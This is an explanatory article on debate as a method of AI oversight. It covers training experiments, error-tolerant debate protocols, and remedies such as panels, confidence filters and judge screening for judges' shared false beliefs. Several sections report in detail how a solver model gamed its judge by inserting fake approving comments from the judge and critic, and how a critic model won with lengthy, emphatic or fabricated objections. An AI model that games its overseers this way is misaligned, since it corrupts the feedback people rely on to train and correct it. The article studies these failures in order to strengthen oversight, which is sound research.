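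The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that they never updated. In debate, one copy of the trained model (Alice) wrote a solution, another (Bob) criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution with no critique. In these two conditions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. A third condition rewarded Alice directly for matching the answer key.

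| What Alice's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading her solution alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge reading her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% | Held up |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Training with the answer key gives a rough ceiling. It beat the baseline by 4.7 points, and debate beat the baseline by 2.1, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. That percentage is imprecise because both differences are small and the ceiling comes from a single training run.

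Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up. In the baseline, the judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answer was right, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. A developer with an answer key could stop training when accuracy peaked, but there would be no key for the questions on which people want to use debate, so the developer couldn't tell when to stop.

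### How the solver fooled the judge

In the baseline, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions in the voice of an approving judge, or of a critic who could find nothing wrong. About 90% of her solutions had such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9. The secretary always types the top letter next, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice answered 128. She assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and that the secretary types it before the others. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed, so the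 correct answer is 704. Alice's solution included an imaginary Bob who found the logic sound and an imaginary judge who called it clean. The real judge repeated her reasoning and accepted her answer.

Alice did not develop these habits with a real Bob, though she still took shortcuts. In one debate she found the minimum of an expression by using a value that the quantities in the problem could not produce. Bob pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against her. Bob had narrowed a long solution to one step that the judge could check, which is how debate is supposed to work.

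### How the critic fooled the judge

Bob could exploit the judge as well. In early experiments with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. The published results come from debates that limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way like this, but they acknowledge that a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

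Bob was still dishonest under the limits. The standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything and used bold type and emphatic language to press trivial objections. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and cutting its replies to under 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

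Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt. They accept that Bob may lie as long as Alice learns to answer correctly, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. Alice did learn to answer correctly on these mathematics problems, but if the judge had a confident false belief, Bob's lies could instead teach Alice to avoid the true answer.

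According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that the solver became more accurate even as the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. Judge hacking got worse during debate training. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by restricting its reasoning. In both experiments, the solver improved while its critic learned to deceive.

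It is less clear that the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues say that critics that did not learn alongside Alice were no more helpful than no critic. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who approximated training by generating many responses and keeping the best, and found that optimising the critic added little.

### Whether instructions or rewards decide

Bob's refusal to concede suggests that debaters follow the reward when it conflicts with their instructions. Alice did the same, with a better result. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Alice complied at first but abandoned the instruction over training and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The researchers think solving the problem was the easier way to win.

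If debaters win more often by agreeing with a judge's false belief, telling them to be honest is unlikely to be enough. Kenton and colleagues say the instruction to deceive was a mild test, because a model that had already learned to deceive might not stop so easily.

In another experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify her answers as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The model could evidently learn to recognise the truth much faster than it could learn to persuade the judge of it.

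Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have stuck to its first assessment, or that its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from. Only the first explanation would resemble an entrenched false belief. They could tell the two apart by recording the judge's verdicts before Bob speaks and reporting how often the wrong ones were corrected. If the judge sticks to its first assessment, Bob's training should improve results mainly where the judge was undecided.

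### Mistakes in checking and beliefs about the world

The mathematics results are not evidence that debate training can overcome a judge's false beliefs. Bold type, length and fake endorsements can help a debater defend almost any answer, so both sides can use them, and a rule such as a word limit can make them less effective. A false belief favours one answer before the debate starts, so it helps only the debater defending that answer, and a word limit does not remove that advantage.

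The mathematics judge could also check a disputed step itself. It solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own, so it often had a good chance of following a sound objection. A judge who thinks supersonic airliners never existed cannot test that belief by redoing a calculation. Kenton and colleagues warn that on questions that cannot be checked this way, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds plausible.

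Their form of debate keeps both debaters from defending the same falsehood, since Bob always opposes Alice. But Alice could still gain by tailoring her answer to a false belief that Bob usually can't talk the judge out of, because if she told the truth, Bob would defend that belief against her.

To use a judge's beliefs, a debater would have to learn what they are, and that may be harder than learning a general trick. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. False beliefs may be specific too, since knowing that a judge is wrong about airliners doesn't help in a debate about vaccines. But a debater could learn to work out what any judge thinks and say it. The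 models in the 2025 experiment already did this when they were given a description of the judge.

### Measuring tailoring during training

None of these experiments measured whether debaters learn during training to tailor what they say to a judge's false belief. A direct test would use factual questions with expert-checked answers that the debaters get right outside a debate. It would need two model judges, one that is consistently and confidently wrong about some of the questions without having been told to be, and one that is right about them. The debaters would be free to choose their answers, even the same one, and their reward would depend only on the verdict.

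The researchers would train copies of the same model with each judge. If the copies trained with the mistaken judge came to give its false answers more often than the other copies, but still answered correctly outside the debate, they would be tailoring their answers to the judge. A model that had merely forgotten the truth would get the question wrong in both settings. The researchers could also train one model with both judges and tell it which one it was facing. If its answer changed whenever the judge did, that would be even clearer evidence of tailoring. The researchers should leave some of the questions that the mistaken judge gets wrong out of the training, to test whether the model has memorised a few rewarded answers or learned to work out what this judge believes.

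The researchers would also assign the sides at regular intervals and measure how often the true answer beats the judge's false one. This would show whether debaters who choose the falsehood are following the reward or have missed a better strategy. The researchers would start some runs with models that have already practised arguing for the truth, to test whether the outcome depends on that early skill, as the earlier payoff examples suggest.

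People judge too slowly to supply the verdicts for a whole training run, but they could judge debates between the finished models. The researchers would need to recruit people who hold the same false belief as the mistaken judge and record their answers before the debates.

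## Panels, narrower questions and other remedies for errors judges share

If debaters earn rewards by defending a judge's false belief, a developer can try to improve the judging, for example by asking narrower questions, combining several judges, discarding doubtful verdicts or choosing judges more carefully. Most of these remedies work better on scattered mistakes than on systematic errors, which judges make repeatedly and in the same direction.

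### What the safety case assumes about people

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from UK AISI, relies on good human input, because whether honest arguments win depends on how people judge the claims at which debates end. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025), who co-wrote the sketch, identifies systematic human error as one of its weak points and looks for a less demanding assumption that people might actually meet.

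He starts from an ideal procedure, M, that splits a question into smaller ones and puts the smallest to people. Running M in full would take far too many human answers, so a debate follows only one branch. H stands for the people and is what complexity theory calls an oracle, which M can question but can't look inside. H returns a probability distribution over answers, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way.

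The debate is safe only if M would give a safe answer when run in full with these people. M can correct for people's random mistakes by asking a question many times and taking the most common answer. This doesn't work when people reliably make the same mistake, so M then has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving considers this a demanding requirement.

### Tolerating errors in unknown places

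His weaker assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of the questions in some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. (He hopes developers can deal separately with errors whose location they know.)

He then changes the rules of debate. Alice tries to establish a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob first chooses a rule, R, that marks certain questions. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes. The only limit is that R may mark no more than a share ε of questions:

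Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from μ

If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on an ε share of the questions. This protects the developer from falsehoods that depend on human mistakes, as long as those mistakes affect no more than an ε share of the questions. Bob can then mark and correct them all.

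The rule does not help Alice establish a truth that the judge rejects. Suppose ε is 1% and one question in 10,000 concerns supersonic flight. Bob can mark 100 questions in every 10,000, enough to cover that one and perhaps those about old timetables and museum exhibits. If Alice says that supersonic airliners never flew, she loses because Bob corrects the judge's answers. If she says they did, she may also lose, because Bob can falsify the answers she needs. The developer gets no verdict for either statement. Although the judge is still mistaken, this is safer than a wrong verdict, and Alice no longer gains by repeating the mistake.

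It also matters which questions count towards ε. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring to them. Debaters might steer most debates towards a few strange questions, so people could be right on 99% of ordinary questions and wrong on most of the ones that decide debates. A developer can observe the debaters' questions by watching debates, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. Whichever set of questions is used, the error limit is still an assumption.

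Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and using Cliff to decide whether to reject each question. Resetting Cliff every time keeps his policy from changing halfway through, and testing him on a sample of questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance. Irving isn't sure how to avoid this, and he is also less sure what the protocol achieves when the debaters have limited computing power.

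### Whether anyone can know the error rate

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wants an assumption that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that need debate have no known correct answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving replied that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team with more expertise and time. Comparing ordinary judges with that team would give some information about ε if the developer also knew μ, which he admitted is hard to know. Alternatively, the developer could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He conceded that this sets ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe, and that it "isn't amazing".

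The comparison with experts would miss any error the experts share. If judges are wrong on 5% of questions and the experts make the same mistake on 2%, the two groups disagree on only 3%, and the developer would set ε too low. The other option measures how much caution is practical for the developer, which may have nothing to do with how often people are wrong.

Dai also doubted that many true statements could survive Bob's rejections. He imagined a debate about whether a computer program ever stops, with an oracle that answers such questions. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob could reject every one of them, and Alice would have to prove her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply did not address it. The supersonic example suggests that factual disputes have the same problem. Dai's argument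 requires Bob to know the question before he chooses his rule, as he does in the version with Cliff.

A single error rate may also be too simple. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push those mistakes in a predictable direction. An ε measured with rested judges and honest speakers might therefore be too low for a debate with a skilled liar. *Can we trust the judge* proposes adding methods from cognitive science to debate experiments. These methods might show when judges are most likely to go wrong.

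### Reaching the answer through smaller claims

An honest debater may be able to avoid disputing a judge's false belief directly by relying on other claims that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge is sure that no airliner has ever carried passengers faster than sound. The debater says that a Concorde flight from London to New York took about three and a half hours, that the distance is about 5,500 kilometres, and that sound travels at less than 1,250 kilometres an hour. The judge has no opinion about flight times and can do the division, which gives about 1,570 kilometres an hour. The judge has accepted everything needed for the conclusion without first having to give up the false belief.

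Splitting the question into smaller claims fails if the false belief also affects how the judge assesses those claims. The judge may reason that no aircraft could cover the distance in that time, so the timetable must be wrong, and may dismiss a passenger's diary and a museum's records for the same reason.

Each extra claim also gives the opponent another target. If the judge accepts each true claim 90% of the time, independently, an argument that needs three claims succeeds 73% of the time. One that needs ten succeeds 35% of the time, about as often as debate corrected mistaken people in the experiments on false general beliefs.

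In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) study recursive debates, in which debaters keep splitting a problem into simpler ones. They designed their protocol to limit obfuscated arguments, in which a flaw is hard to find among many steps. A judge who gets the last step wrong is a separate problem.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But current methods assume that one person can judge each part correctly, and experts will still disagree about some parts of hard research questions, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another.

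They also warn that people can judge every part correctly and still combine the parts badly. For example, people might count ten papers as ten separate reasons to trust an AI system when all ten rely on the same theory of how it works and so could all be wrong together. Likewise, a timetable, a brochure and a passenger count are not three independent pieces of evidence about Concorde if the airline's press office produced them all.

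### When a majority vote helps

Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote among randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy for belief bias. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The table gives results for panels of three and seven judges. In the first row, all the judges start out wrong, and the correction rate is one-third, as in the human experiments.

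| One judge right | Majority of three right | Majority of seven right |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |

A panel's vote improves accuracy when judges are right more than half the time and reduces it when they are usually wrong. If judges always make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is exactly as accurate as one judge.

A panel's higher average accuracy can hide the errors its judges share. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, where they share a false belief. One judge is right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of three is right 67% of the time. All of that gain comes from the questions on which the judges had no shared error.

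### Votes among people

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants from their human experiments into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. They took the majority of the answers that each group's members had given alone, before any discussion. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it, an improvement that remained significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028).

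This 19-point gain overstates the effect of voting. Of the 216 people, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, so individual accuracy rose by 13 points. Voting exaggerates any change in accuracy that crosses 50%. If independent judges improved from about 45% to 58%, groups of three would improve from 43% to 62%, which is almost exactly what happened. On that calculation, voting lowered accuracy by about two points before the debate and raised it by about four afterwards.

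In half of the groups, most members held the false general belief. The majority in these groups was right in seven of 36 cases (19.4%) before the debate and 15 (41.7%) afterwards. That increase was not significant after adjustment (p = 0.387), and most of these groups were still wrong. Individuals with a false general belief did about as well, with 44% right after a debate when the three versions of the experiment are taken together. In groups where most members held the true belief, the majority was right in 66.7% of cases before the debate and 83.3% afterwards.

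Carro and colleagues also weighted each person's vote by their confidence after the debate, so one person at 90 could outvote two at 40. Weighted votes were right in 65.3% of all groups, the highest figure for any of their methods with people. But they were right in only two more groups than a simple majority, and in only one more among groups with mostly false beliefs.

### Discussion among people

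Letting judges talk to each other did not make them more accurate. After reading a debate and giving their verdicts, 127 people discussed the question online for three to ten minutes, in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

Another 105 people each joined a chat with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. In both versions, people became more confident after the discussion, but not clearly more accurate.

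Discussion did help groups solve reasoning problems such as the marriage puzzle, but anyone who had the right answer to those problems could prove it. These participants were instead discussing facts about unfamiliar technology, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

### Uniform and diverse panels of models

Carro and colleagues also assembled panels of three or seven model judges with planted beliefs, in which either the true or the false side had a majority of one. Uniform panels used only Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five commercial models, and each judge had a different persona.

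In uniform panels, the majority vote mostly reproduced the belief most judges had received. When two of three judges had the false belief, the vote was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. When four of seven judges had it, the vote's accuracy rose only from 16.7% to 20.7%. When most judges had the true belief, the vote was right more than 90% of the time after the debate.

The researchers also let panels discuss the question for three rounds. The next table shows the share of individual judges in panels of seven who were right.

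| Panel of seven | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, four with the true belief | 56.4% | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Uniform, four with the false belief | 44.7% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Diverse, four with the true belief | 65.3% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| Diverse, four with the false belief | 57.2% | 53.3% | 56.9% |

Across both kinds of majority, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1% in uniform panels and raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% in diverse ones. The difference between these changes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

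The benefit was smallest in diverse panels with a false majority, which needed it most. In those panels, the debate set the judges back, and discussion only returned them to about where they had started. Diverse panels also began with an advantage, because the planted false belief took hold less firmly in them. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so it's unclear which mattered. They did not test voting in diverse panels.

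Much of the difference comes from how judges in the minority responded. In uniform panels of seven, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Requiring agreement also lowered accuracy in uniform panels of three, from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, although the researchers counted panels that never agreed (4.1%) as wrong.

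### Juries that a debater can study

Carro and colleagues describe *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) as arguing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. Voudouris and colleagues also predict that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias, and the results from the uniform panels fit that prediction. Their open questions include how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to combine people with AI models.

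Voudouris and colleagues think it is crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the average case, because their debaters defended assigned statements.

In the argument that needs ten claims, one judge who accepts each true claim 90% of the time accepts all ten 35% of the time. If three judges make independent errors, their majority accepts each claim 97.2% of the time and all ten 75% of the time. But if all three reject the same claims, the panel accepts all ten only 35% of the time, the same as one judge, and an opponent who has studied the judges will know which claim to attack.

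Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar when AI systems do research for human approval. Training would remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they are least likely to catch. Adding reviewers who miss the same errors would not change which errors remain.

### Setting aside doubtful verdicts

A developer could also refuse to rely on some verdicts. Irving and colleagues suggested that it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge with confidence. Carro and colleagues tried filtering human verdicts by confidence, and the stricter of the confidence filters raised accuracy but kept 27.6% of the verdicts. Out of every 100 verdicts, it keeps about 21 right and 7 wrong, and discards about 41 right and 32 wrong.

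The filter is useful only if mistaken judges are less confident than correct ones, and a shared false belief can make people both wrong and confident. In the basic version of the human experiment, people with a false general belief finished with an average confidence of 70, compared with 66 for people with a true one, although they were far less accurate. Among the 216 people in the voting groups, those with a true belief were slightly more confident.

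Filtering out less confident verdicts could do harm when models have planted false beliefs. Carro and colleagues measured how well a judge's confidence after the debate separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is equivalent to how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so uninformative ratings would score 50%. Judges with a true belief scored between 83% and 89%, and judges with a false belief scored between 10% and 37%. Keeping only the misinformed judges' most confident verdicts would therefore have raised the proportion of wrong answers.

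Discarding uncertain verdicts would also affect what debaters learn in training. An honest debater who raised a judge's confidence in the truth from 5% to 50% would receive no reward, because the developer would discard that verdict. Debates in which the judge remained sure of the falsehood would still count in training.

### Selecting and training judges

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues also propose giving more weight to better judges. They suggest identifying these judges with separate tests or by comparing their verdicts with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote. If most judges shared an error, comparison with the majority would mark down the few who were right.

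Separate tests avoid that problem. Irving and colleagues cite work by Stanovich and West, who partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness. They also cite Torrens, who found less belief bias in people who were better at imagining alternative versions of an argument's premises. But these tests measure a general habit of reasoning, and someone who reasons well may still hold a false belief about a particular subject, such as supersonic flight.

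A developer could instead screen judges with questions on the same subject that have known answers. In the voting groups, a single question about the general topic separated panels that were right 83.3% of the time after the debate from panels that were right 41.7%. Part of that gap existed before the debate, so screening would mostly select people who already knew more. Screening also requires the developer to know which general belief is true, so it can't remove an error the developer shares.

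The wording of the judge's instructions may matter too. Irving and colleagues cite evidence that people score higher on science tests when they are asked about knowledge instead of belief. A debate judge could likewise be asked which answer the evidence supports, without having to endorse it. This might help someone whose friendships or identity depend on the belief, but probably not someone who is simply misinformed. Irving and colleagues also cite two studies that found time pressure affected belief bias and a third that did not.

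Irving and colleagues thought teaching or practice might make people better judges. Each person in Carro and colleagues' experiment judged only one debate, so the experiment could not show any effect of practice. A better test would be to give people debates that contradict a common misconception, tell them the right answers afterwards, and then check whether they correct a different misconception more often than untrained judges. Bowkis and colleagues think choosing and training judges carefully would improve the feedback AI systems receive, but probably not enough for the hardest research questions.
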